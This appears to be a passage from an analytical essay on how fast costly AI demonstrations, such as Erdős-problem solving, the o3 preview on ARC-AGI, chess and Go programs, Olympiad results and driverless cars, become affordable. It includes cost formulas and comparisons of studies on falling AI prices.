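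The repeated successes are good evidence against luck. On a first look, Bloom thinks the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, as do the four proofs of problem 126. By Harding and Sharadin's test, Astra can probably solve both problems, though six out of six is compatible with a true success rate of about 61%. One success in three attempts on problems 548 and 571 is too little to show reliability. Astra's ceiling was five conjectures and its floor was two.

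Astra's score may understate its mathematical ability, because it also had to write everything in Lean. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites evidence that extra demands like this can hide what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the original solution could cite.

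The failures turned out to be weak evidence of what was possible. Epoch AI had made 172 attempts on 56 of the unsolved conjectures, all of which failed. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them through a large release of proofs by OpenAI. At least twelve conjectures that Astra had failed to solve were therefore solved within about two months.

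### Attempts on hundreds of problems

Google DeepMind had tried a broader and mostly easier collection in December 2025. Its researchers ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent based on the Gemini model, on all 700 problems then marked open on Bloom's website. Aletheia includes a verifier that judges its own answers, and this passed 212 of them. Mathematicians were able to grade 200, and Feng and colleagues report the results in full:

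- 137 were fundamentally wrong.
- 50 were technically correct but answered a misreading of the question, often a trivial one.
- 13 were correct and answered the question that Erdős had meant.

Eight of those 13 solutions were already in the literature. The other five seemed new, though the team judged that none would make a research paper on its own and that some were at the level of graduate exercises. The count of new solutions was nine before the team searched the literature thoroughly, and *LeanMarathon* (2026) later put it at four.

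The success rate depends on which answers and problems are counted. It is 6.5% if 13 of the 200 graded answers count as good, and 0.7% if only the five new solutions are counted, out of all 700 problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against dividing 13 by 700, because the 13 include answers found in the literature and nobody had checked that all 700 problems were open. A separate DeepMind project resolved nine of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems (2.5%), but some were only parts or variants of the original problems.

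On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unnamed internal model. They cover 372 groups of related results, from about 4,000 problems given to the model. If each group answered one problem, the success rate would be about 9% (372 of about 4,000). But some results are partial, and the company published only those it considered significant. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI did not release the prompts.

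Many of the manuscripts still await a full check. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that about half of the results were released without full verification. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, says that an error-finding agent he helped develop found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had missed in 11 of the preprints.

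At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thought some contained errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems the model had failed to solve.

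The doubtful manuscripts hardly matter for (a). If even a few dozen of the Lean proofs establish what they are supposed to, an AI system can solve open research problems in many fields. But the doubts are a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on a particular manuscript.

### Whose ability is it?

Liu defines an agent as a model plus a harness (another word for a scaffold), and he gives cases in which the harness made the difference. GPT-6 Astra failed to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a statement in algebraic geometry, even with expert guidance. Pharos, a harness that runs several copies of the same model as a research group, found one in 20 hours with no guidance. Liu works on these systems and selected the cases, so they show how much a harness can add, which may be more than it usually adds.

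But on a benchmark of conjectures about whole-number sequences, an agent with Epoch AI's more elaborate scaffold and its library of papers was only as accurate as a basic agent with minimal tools. It is safest to credit a success to the whole combination of model, scaffold and budget that produced it, such as Astra in Epoch AI's scaffold with a $300 budget.

The organisation contributes by choosing which problems to try, as well as by paying. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems, and people soon reported similar results from models the public could already use. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that Claude Fable had reproduced about half of the results within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. A commentator quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased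 Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* said that Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol had each solved one of the ten problems in an ordinary chat window.

If these reports are right, the cheaper models already had the ability, but nobody had given them the right problem. (Knowing that a problem is solvable is a hint, so the second solution is easier than the first.) Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their benchmark tests only problem solving, and that in much of mathematics finding the right question is harder.

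Sometimes money sets an organisation apart. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reported allegations by Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, that OpenAI had used their ideas on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and then spent about $15 million on computing to find a solution. OpenAI denied the allegations. If the figure is even roughly right, very few organisations could have afforded to do the same, whatever model they had.

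### When one success is enough

Someone needs to find a proof or a faster algorithm only once, and afterwards anyone can use it. A low success rate is therefore tolerable for results like these, and a short calculation shows how low it can be.

Suppose that each attempt costs c and succeeds with chance p, and that the buyer keeps paying until one succeeds. The buyer always pays for the first attempt, pays for a second with probability 1 − p, for a third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. The expected bill is

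c + c(1 − p) + c(1 − p)² + … = c/p

The search is worth starting if the result is worth more than the cost per attempt divided by the success rate, plus the cost of checking. At $5 per attempt and a success rate of one in 1,000, the expected cost before checking is $5,000, which is cheap for an algorithm that saves a company $100,000 a year.

Epoch AI's estimate of $10,000 per solution is c/p, with c = $300 and p = 2/68. Because this is an average, a buyer who made 34 such attempts, for $10,200 in total, would still have a 36% chance of getting no solution. The average also covers very different problems. Astra solved problem 74 every time, for about $160 an attempt, and may have had no chance on some of the others. A buyer can't tell in advance which kind a new problem is. After each failure, the buyer should lower the estimate of p for that problem, which raises c/p, and at some point it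 makes sense to try a different problem.

The cost of the successful attempts alone is a poor substitute for c/p. Astra's proof of problem 571 cost $617, but only one of three attempts succeeded. If the two failures cost as much each, the estimated c/p is about $1,850. *h1* reports only the cost of successful runs, so it gives no figure for problem 125, on which all sixteen runs failed.

Checking a result can take very little computing. In August 2026 Alpöge and two colleagues, working with Claude, announced a Hadamard matrix of order 668, the smallest order for which nobody had found one. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which the products of matching entries in any two different rows add up to zero. An ordinary laptop can check this in moments, no matter how many searches failed before the matrix was found.

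When people have to check every candidate, their work grows with the number of wrong answers. DeepMind's mathematicians graded 200 answers to find five new solutions, or 40 for each. If grading took two hours per answer, each solution would have taken 80 hours of skilled work, not counting the search for earlier solutions, which the team found to be the longest and most arduous step. Poor writing also makes checking harder. One mathematician found an OpenAI manuscript on a favourite problem of his so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

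Most paid work has to be done again for each new case. A company that answers customers' complaints gets different ones every day and can rarely reuse an old answer. For each good reply, it has to pay c/p, the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, plus the cost of checking. At $5 an attempt and a success rate of one in 1,000, a good reply would cost $5,000 on average before checking, and someone would have to read about 1,000 drafts to find it. At a success rate of 90%, it would cost $5.56.

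## What became of abilities first shown at great cost?

When a job has to be repeated for each new case, an expensive success has little use until the price falls. Claim (b) is that the price will fall soon. The o3 preview is a good test of this because ARC Prize recorded how much text the model wrote and has since measured newer models on the same puzzles.

### What the o3 preview's last points cost

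The preview scored 75.7% on the 100 unpublished puzzles of ARC Prize's main test with six samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024. The increase in samples raised the number of tokens generated per puzzle from 335,000 to 57 million and the time per puzzle from 1.3 minutes to 13.8.

An increase of 172 times is about 7.4 doublings, so the gain of 11.8 points is roughly 1.6 points per doubling. By ARC Prize's current figures, the six-sample run cost $2,680, or about $35 per puzzle solved. The larger run cost $456,000 and solved about 12 more puzzles, or about $38,000 for each extra one.

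If each further doubling had also added 1.6 points, a score of 98% would have cost roughly $440,000 per puzzle. Two measurements are too few to establish a curve, but they suggest that buying more samples from the same model was an impractical way to reach 98%.

These dollar figures depend on which model's token price ARC Prize applies to the preview. Its first estimate was about $3,400 per puzzle according to Sherwood News, or around $3,000 according to Tom's Guide. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, then the most expensive model in the industry, and the estimate rose to about $30,000. In December 2025 it switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which gives the present $4,560. The number of tokens was the same throughout, so any claim about how far the price has fallen since 2024 needs to include the starting estimate.

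A high score did not strictly require a huge budget even in 2024. Chollet mentioned in his report on o3 that a large ensemble of entries to ARC Prize's low-budget competition could score 81% on a different, private set of puzzles from the one used to test o3. Pooling many programs is itself a kind of selection, but each program used very little computing power.

### A year of falling prices

Chollet predicted that "cost-performance will likely improve quite dramatically over the next few months and years".

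The first few months were disappointing, because the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored only 41% to 53%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) says that the released model could not use as much computing as the preview and that OpenAI had tuned it for chat. It was also a smaller model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. At its high setting, the released model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize left the result off the leaderboard because the model tended to return answers to the easier puzzles first.

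Lower scores were already getting cheaper. A small model released alongside o3, called o4-mini, scored 21% for about five cents per puzzle, while o1-pro had needed about $11 for a similar score. Higher scores followed within a year:

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $27 |
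| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

ARC Prize named the original puzzles ARC-AGI-1 after it had made harder ones. The Gemini 3 Pro figures come from a forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). In *GPT-5.2*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes ARC Prize's announcement of the GPT-5.2 Pro result, which described an efficiency improvement of about 390 times in one year.

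That number depends heavily on the starting point. It would be about 290 with ARC Prize's first estimate for the preview, and about 2,600 with the March 2025 estimate. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) object that the fall "largely reflects reduced test-time parallelism", meaning the newer system took fewer samples. Their paper, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, surveys 82 approaches to the puzzles.

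The whole saving came from generating fewer tokens, since the price per token went up. OpenAI charged $168 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2 Pro, about twice the price that ARC Prize assumed for the preview. At $168 per million, GPT-5.2 Pro's $11.64 covered at most 69,000 tokens, little more than the roughly 56,000 that the preview generated in each sample.

But the objection would count against (b) only if taking fewer samples had lowered the score. GPT-5.2 Pro scored three points higher than the preview had with 1,024 samples, so an improvement in the model had replaced nearly all of the sampling.

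Starting from the preview's larger run still exaggerates the fall in cost, because that run was so wasteful. The six-sample run is a fairer starting point. Eleven months later, Gemini 3 Pro reached almost the same score for about one fifty-fourth of the cost. Even that decline is much faster than the five- to tenfold a year that Epoch AI gives as typical.

Chollet had also predicted that the models would soon compete with people on cost. ARC Prize had paid people $5 per puzzle, and GPT-5.2 Pro still cost more than twice that. Claude Opus 4.6 cost less than half of the $5 about 14 months after the prediction, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about a tenth of it.

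However, $5 per puzzle was generous pay. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve one of the original puzzles, so $5 per puzzle amounts to $600 an hour. People who tested the harder set also received $115 to $150 for attending, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. At $20 an hour, 30 seconds of work costs 17 cents, about a third of what Gemini 3.1 Pro costs. Vahdati and colleagues judged that even the most efficient leading models cost 20 to 40 times as much as human effort. Chollet was right that costs would fall and about how fast, but whether the models are now cheaper than people depends on what the people are paid.

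### Did the ability get cheaper, or only the score?

A company can lower the price of a benchmark score by training its models on similar tasks, without making them much better at anything else. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training set. When Chollet wrote his report, ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it had helped.

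ARC Prize released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The format is the same, but the puzzles need several steps of reasoning and take people about five minutes on average. The released o3 scored 2.9% at its medium setting, and ARC Prize later measured 6.5% at its high setting. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 90.4% for that model. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 scores above 90% on both sets at a negligible cost per task.

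Late in 2025 the company Poetiq achieved a high-budget result on the harder set with a scaffold that made Gemini 3 Pro improve its candidate solutions over many rounds. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scaffold raised the model's score from 31% at $0.81 per task to 54% at $31. In December GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task. According to The Decoder, one observer objected that Poetiq's approach was specific to these puzzles. That may well be true of the scaffold, but GPT-5.2 came within about a point of its score at a sixteenth of the cost.

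The method of training a model for such puzzles is publicly known. A developer asks the model to invent new puzzles and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats the process. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that this can produce millions of puzzles, enough to cover most of the range from which the hidden puzzles are drawn. NVARC, the team that won ARC Prize's 2025 competition, relied heavily on synthetic puzzles. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reports that NVARC trained its model, which had at most 4 billion parameters, on 3.26 million samples. The model scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at 20 cents per task.

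There is some evidence that commercial models have also been trained on such puzzles. The puzzles are given to a model as grids of numbers, and ARC Prize's prompt does not mention the benchmark or say which number stands for which colour. Gemini 3 Deep Think nevertheless used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning, calling 3 green and 6 magenta. Chollet and colleagues conclude that models are now overfitting to both sets of puzzles, whether or not the developers intended it, but they cannot measure the size of the effect. Use of the colour code shows that a model has been exposed to such puzzles, but not that the exposure produced its score.

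Chollet had praised the preview for adapting to tasks that were new to it. If later models were trained on millions of similar puzzles, some of them may reach the same score using a different ability, and the price of adapting to new tasks may have fallen much less than the price of reaching that score.

ARC Prize's third benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, is a partial test of whether ability on the original ARC puzzles carries over to other tasks. It consists of small games with no instructions, in which the player has to discover the goal, and it scores a system by how few moves it needs compared with people. In March 2026 every leading model scored below 1%, even though models of that generation scored above 90% on the original puzzles, so much of the ability that had become cheap on the puzzles evidently did not carry over to the games.

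The gap did not last. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline to carry out a solution. The same doubt applies here, since developers may have practised on similar games. The price of the original score has certainly collapsed, and the price of the underlying ability has probably fallen too, though nobody has measured by how much.

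### Chess and Go

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 purpose-built chess chips, beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by 3½ to 2½. It could examine about 200 million positions a second. IBM retired it after the match.

In late 2006 Deep Fritz, a commercial program running on a PC with two processors, beat the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4 to 2. It examined about 8 million positions a second. Three years later Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires on a mobile phone, scoring 9½ out of 10 while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. Its performance rating was 2898, compared with Kasparov's rating of about 2800 in 1997, though ten games against weaker opponents give only a rough estimate.

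Deep Blue's ability therefore took between nine and twelve years to reach ordinary hardware. Faster chips explain only part of this. The phone searched about a ten-thousandth as many positions per second as Deep Blue, so its program must have been far better at choosing which positions to examine and at judging them. The ability became affordable as programmers found ways to do with less search, even though a sceptic in 1997 could fairly have called Deep Blue a triumph of brute-force search, which is claim (c).

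The hardware needed to play Go at a professional level shrank sharply within two years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 using 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips. The version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016 used 48 TPUs, Google's own AI chips. In October 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which ran on a single machine with four TPUs and beat the Lee Sedol version by 100 games to none.

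AlphaGo Zero also shows how a neural network can gain skill from search. It played against itself, searching ahead before each move, and DeepMind trained its network to predict the moves that the search chose. The next round of search used the improved network and found even better moves. By the end, the network playing without search had a rating of 3,055 on DeepMind's scale, close to the 3,144 of the 2015 version with its whole cluster.

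Part of the cost had moved from playing to training, because AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games against itself. But a developer pays for training only once. By 2019, anyone with a home computer and a good graphics card could download KataGo, a free program, and play a superhuman opponent.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People first translated the problems into a formal language. The systems solved four of the six problems and earned 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. They took minutes to solve one problem and up to three days to solve others. Students get two sessions of four and a half hours each.

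A year later an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think each earned 35 points, enough for gold. Both worked in ordinary language and kept to the students' time limits. Neither company published the cost, and it can't be inferred from the time taken, because running more computers at once can shorten the wait.

As with o3, the product was weaker than the demonstration. In August 2025 Google released a faster version of Deep Think to subscribers who paid about $250 a month, and in Google's own tests it reached only bronze level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In November the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that anyone can download, and reported a gold-level score on the same problems. The model generated and checked many candidate proofs, and the problems had been public for months. The result shows that outsiders could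 reach the score, but not that they could do so cheaply.

By August 2026 developers were announcing solutions to open research problems, so leading AI systems had moved beyond Olympiad problems within two years of the silver medal. The cost of a gold-medal performance is much less clear than the cost of an ARC-AGI-1 score, because the companies that first reached that level did not disclose what they spent.

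### Driverless cars

In November 2007 the American defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless cars at a disused air base in California. The cars had to cover about 60 miles of streets, obey traffic rules and cope with other vehicles, some driven by people. Six of the eleven finalists finished, and Boss, a car from Carnegie Mellon University, won the $2 million prize.

Google started a driverless car project in 2009 and hired several engineers who had competed in DARPA's races. The project became the company Waymo, which opened a taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, thirteen years after the last of those races, with nobody in the driver's seat. By the spring of 2025 Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week, but still in only a few cities.

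The equipment got cheaper much sooner. Several cars in the race carried a rotating laser scanner that sold for about $75,000. In 2017 Waymo announced that it had cut the cost of such a scanner by about 90%. A taxi service was still not possible, because the cars were not yet reliable enough.

This is because crashes are rare, so it takes many miles to show that a car is safe. If a car drives 60 miles without a crash, its true crash rate could be as high as one every 20 miles, by the same rule that limits how high a success rate could be after a run of failures. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every half a million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is at least that safe, a company needs about 1.5 million miles without a crash, or 25,000 times the 60 miles Boss drove. Deaths are so much rarer that the same test for them would take hundreds of millions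 of miles.

The race was also easier than city driving. It had no pedestrians or traffic lights, yet two of the finishers, from MIT and Cornell, collided at low speed. On real streets, a single accident can undo years of work. In October 2023 a driverless taxi from Waymo's rival Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and a little over a year later its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi project.

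### Why some prices fall faster than others

Chollet and colleagues argue that reasoning systems can reliably automate a type of task without new science if the model's training data cover the subject well and software can check the answers. They cite the 2025 Olympiad gold as one example. The older cases also meet the second condition. Software can immediately determine who has won a game of chess or Go, so developers could generate unlimited practice games and train or tune their programs on the results. The same method works for grid puzzles and formal proofs. A carmaker can simulate traffic, but the simulation may leave out unusual events that matter, and developers cannot let a car learn by hitting real pedestrians.

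How often a system can be allowed to fail matters just as much. A puzzle-solver still gets credit for being right 90% of the time, and a chess program can lose a game without hurting anyone. In driving, most of the thirteen years went into dealing with failures that would hardly have shown up in a test of a few hundred miles. A high-budget score of 90% is a poor guide to when an ability will be ready for sale if the buyer needs 99.999%.

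In the fast cases, the demonstrated task was also almost the same as the later use. Chess has the same rules at home as in a championship match, so a program that can beat Kasparov needs only cheaper hardware or a more efficient search to be useful to a hobbyist. The cars at the air base, by contrast, could not yet do most of what they would need to do in everyday use.

A low price does not guarantee wide use either. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues expected existing AI technology to take another five to ten years to spread, even within businesses. They cited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had reported that only about 7% of ChatGPT's free users had tried its "thinking" mode.

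### The cases that people forget

Chess, Go and the ARC puzzles are famous partly because AI abilities first shown on them at great expense later became cheap. A list made up only of such cases will make a fall in price look inevitable.

Suppose that eight out of 20 expensive demonstrations became cheap within five years. If writers remember seven of those eight but only two of the other twelve, their accounts will show a success rate of 78% (seven out of nine), when the true rate is 40%.

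Two OpenAI demonstrations from 2019 seldom appear in these lists. In April, OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game for teams of five. OpenAI retired the system soon afterwards and never sold it. In October, the company showed a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube. The hand succeeded in about 60% of attempts on scrambles that took about 15 rotations to undo, and in 20% on the hardest ones, which took 26. OpenAI later closed the team that built it. Neither case shows that the ability had to stay expensive, because OpenAI stopped working on both and so was no longer trying to lower their cost.

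A fairer sample would include every high-budget result announced in a given year and follow all of them, including those that lead nowhere. It would also have to allow for recent results, some of which have not had time to become cheap. ARC Prize's leaderboard comes closest because it keeps old scores beside new ones and lists the costs. However, it covers only one family of puzzles, which developers have had strong reasons to master.

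## How fast does a fixed level of performance get cheaper, and why?

Researchers have also tracked prices on benchmarks other than the ARC puzzles, across hundreds of models. They agree that prices have fallen, but their estimates of the rate range from about 40% a year to 900-fold a year, largely because they did not all measure the same price.

### Which price?

AI companies charge software developers by the token, so the price per token is the easiest figure to collect. It can mislead, because models differ in how many tokens they spend on a problem and in how many problems they solve. Take three invented models:

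| Model | Price per million tokens | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Tasks solved | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, last year | $10 | 100,000 | $1.00 | 50% | $2.00 |
| B, this year | $10 | 20,000 | $0.20 | 50% | $0.40 |
| C, this year | $5 | 400,000 | $2.00 | 80% | $2.50 |

Claim (b) is about the price of a fixed level of performance, meaning the lowest cost per task at which any available model reaches a given score. For a score of 50%, that price fell fivefold, even though Model B's tokens cost the same as Model A's. Model C's tokens cost half as much, but the best available score now costs twice as much per task as it did last year. The last column shows the price per completed task, which includes the money spent on failures.

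The price per token can be misleading because it can rise even as the cost of reaching a fixed score falls. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI found that o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting matched that score with about 5 million. The total cost fell only about threefold, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much (calculated).

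### The cheapest way to reach a given score

The 900-fold figure comes from an early study that used prices per token. Epoch AI took the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks and looked for the cheapest model that later matched each score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, fell about 40-fold a year. Across all the scores, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

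The top of that range comes from only four models and seven months of data. The models matched GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond between May and December 2024, while the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens. A line through the four points, extended to a full year, gives a drop of roughly 900-fold (calculated). Epoch AI has since conceded that the study is not ideal evidence. It ignored the extra tokens that reasoning models write, and it was probably unusually vulnerable to models that had seen the test questions in training.

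Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, counted the tokens. They recovered old price lists from the Internet Archive, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and multiplied each model's prices by the number of tokens it had used on a benchmark. For each benchmark they then fitted the equation

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

where t is the time in years. The logit is the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, so going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in cost between models with the same score. A value of −1.67, for example, means a 5.3-fold fall.

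The team kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, since a careful buyer would ignore the others. The cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on practice versions of the AIME mathematics exam. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks, the estimate was 4.7-fold, but it came from 13 data points, and the 90% interval includes the possibility that costs did not fall. The team summarises its results as a 5- to 10-fold fall a year.

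The most recent estimate is higher, with costs falling by an average of 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It comes from *The Plunging Price of Thought*, a September 2026 report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, summarised in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). The report tracks the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks over about three years. The rate was 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on chess and other game puzzles.

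Gundlach and colleagues' 90% interval for the AIME runs from 5- to 26-fold, so the two sets of estimates are compatible. Emberson and Roodman also had data from 2026 and considered each model at different reasoning settings and token budgets, which gave them more options for finding the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance.

Both teams found that prices fall faster for newer and harder achievements. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of reaching the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold for the lowest band. Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of reaching a given score falls by 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) when a model first achieves it, and by 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report on the study, the faster early decline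 appeared in only three of the five benchmarks.

Roodman and Bye suggest that the price may fall early on because a company can charge a premium only until competitors catch up. Part of the early fall may also come from an unusually high starting price. The first model to reach a new score is often a company's largest, and the company has often done little yet to reduce its running costs. The o3 preview, which used roughly a thousand samples per puzzle, is an extreme example.

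High-budget results are by definition new and expensive, so the fast early rates probably predict their initial price declines better than the averages do. The averages are a better guide to what happens two or three years later.

### The price across the whole market

Those figures apply to a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough. Most customers don't, and economists who measure inflation need a figure for the whole market. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) calculates one for January 2025 to July 2026 from about 21,000 list prices and a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores.

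Statistical agencies usually compare each product's price with its own price a month earlier. By that method, the price of AI tokens fell by only 7% a year. Companies rarely change a model's price after releasing it, and most of the improvement comes from better models released at about the same price as the old ones. Zhu therefore estimated how prices vary with capability, then how the price of a given capability changed from month to month. Adjusted for capability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

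A fall of 40% a year is only 1.7-fold, far short of 13-fold. Averaging over the market doesn't fully explain the gap, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, and even for the more capable group the lowest price per token fell only 2.3-fold a year. Price per token doesn't reflect the savings when a model reaches the same answer in fewer tokens, which is likely a large part of the difference. The two studies also used different benchmarks and periods, so nobody can yet say how much of the gap each cause explains.

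Before 2025, price per token overstated how fast costs were falling, because new reasoning models wrote far more than the models they replaced. More recently, it has understated the decline because answers have become shorter, as in the FrontierMath example.

Zhu's index fell unevenly. Half of the total decline came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and, later, the small versions of GPT-5 entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, though seven months is a short period and the uncertainty interval allows for a moderate fall or rise.

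The capability scale is also open to question, and estimates of how fast a capability gets cheaper can depend heavily on a few suspect benchmarks. Ten benchmarks link the older models to the newer ones, and six of them behaved differently for models released in different years, as they would if newer models had trained on the questions. Removing those six hardly changed the models' ranking, but it did change the measured distances between them, and by one method the estimated annual price decline shrank from 59% to 32%.

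Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but withdrew the paper's original finding in the November 2026 revision. Every estimate in that revision is compatible with either a rise or a fall in price. The main problem is that the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, applied to all the earlier months. The sample also includes only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman found to be the cheapest at some level, so it can't be used to test their 13-fold estimate.

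### Records keep getting more expensive

Setting a new record has become more expensive even as matching an old score has become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, though these rates are uncertain because each benchmark had only five to seven record-setting models. Both trends can occur together. If computing a given answer becomes ten times cheaper, but the next small gain in score takes a hundred times as much computing, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

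Higher spending also explains some of the progress in scores. Among the models with the best price for their score, performance on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast at a fixed cost as it did when cost could vary. Spending mattered much less for mathematics and software. On the AIME, a model costing $0.10 could match a $1 model from about three months earlier.

### How long is the wait?

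If a cost falls r-fold a year, then after t years a starting cost C₀ has become C₀ / rᵗ. Setting this equal to a target cost C₁ and solving for t gives the waiting time:

t = ln(C₀ / C₁) / ln(r)

The o3 preview provides two tests of how fast the cost per puzzle falls: from the larger run's $4,560 to the $5 that ARC Prize paid people, and from the smaller run's $27 to Gemini 3 Pro's $0.50.

| Yearly fall in cost | From $4,560 to $5 | From $27 to $0.50 |
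|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 13-fold | 2.7 years | 1.6 years |
| 75-fold | 1.6 years | 0.9 years |
| What happened | under 1.2 years | 0.9 years |

The cost of matching the smaller run's performance fell at almost exactly the 75-fold rate. The cost of matching the larger run's fell even faster, because later models needed almost none of its sampling. A forecaster who used the 13-fold average in December 2024 would have underestimated both declines.

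The o3 preview is only one system, but the price in Roodman and Bye's own example also fell faster than their average. On 31 January 2025, OpenAI released a model that scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at 30 cents per question. (Roodman and Bye call it o3, but OpenAI released o3-mini on that date. They also subtract the points expected from guessing, so 81.25% of the answers were right.) Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 1/725 of the cost. At 13-fold a year, that price drop would have taken about two and a half years.

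An error in the starting price changes the wait less than an error in the rate of decline. If prices fall 13-fold a year, doubling C₀ adds ln(2)/ln(13) years, or a little over three months. The ninefold spread in ARC Prize's estimates for the preview changes the wait by about ten months. Assuming a 5-fold annual decline instead of a 75-fold one adds more than two and a half years.

The formula also assumes a constant rate, although Emberson and Roodman found that the rate slows. Suppose the cost initially falls by 66% a quarter, and the logarithmic rate declines linearly over two years until the cost is falling by 32% a quarter, then stays there. The cost would fall about 350-fold in the first two years and would take about 2.6 years to fall from $4,560 to $5, close to the result for a constant 13-fold rate. The average rate works well for large falls in cost but overstates the time needed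 for small ones.

When each new record costs more than the last, it takes longer to fall to a given price. If next year's record costs three times as much as this year's and prices fall 13-fold a year, next year's record will take ln(3)/ln(13) years longer, or about five months, to reach that price. If it costs 18 times as much, it will take more than a year longer.

If only the price per token changed, falling 40% a year as in Zhu's index, the cost would take more than 13 years to drop from $4,560 to $5. A high-budget result can become cheap quickly only if models use fewer tokens on the task.

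### What makes it cheaper

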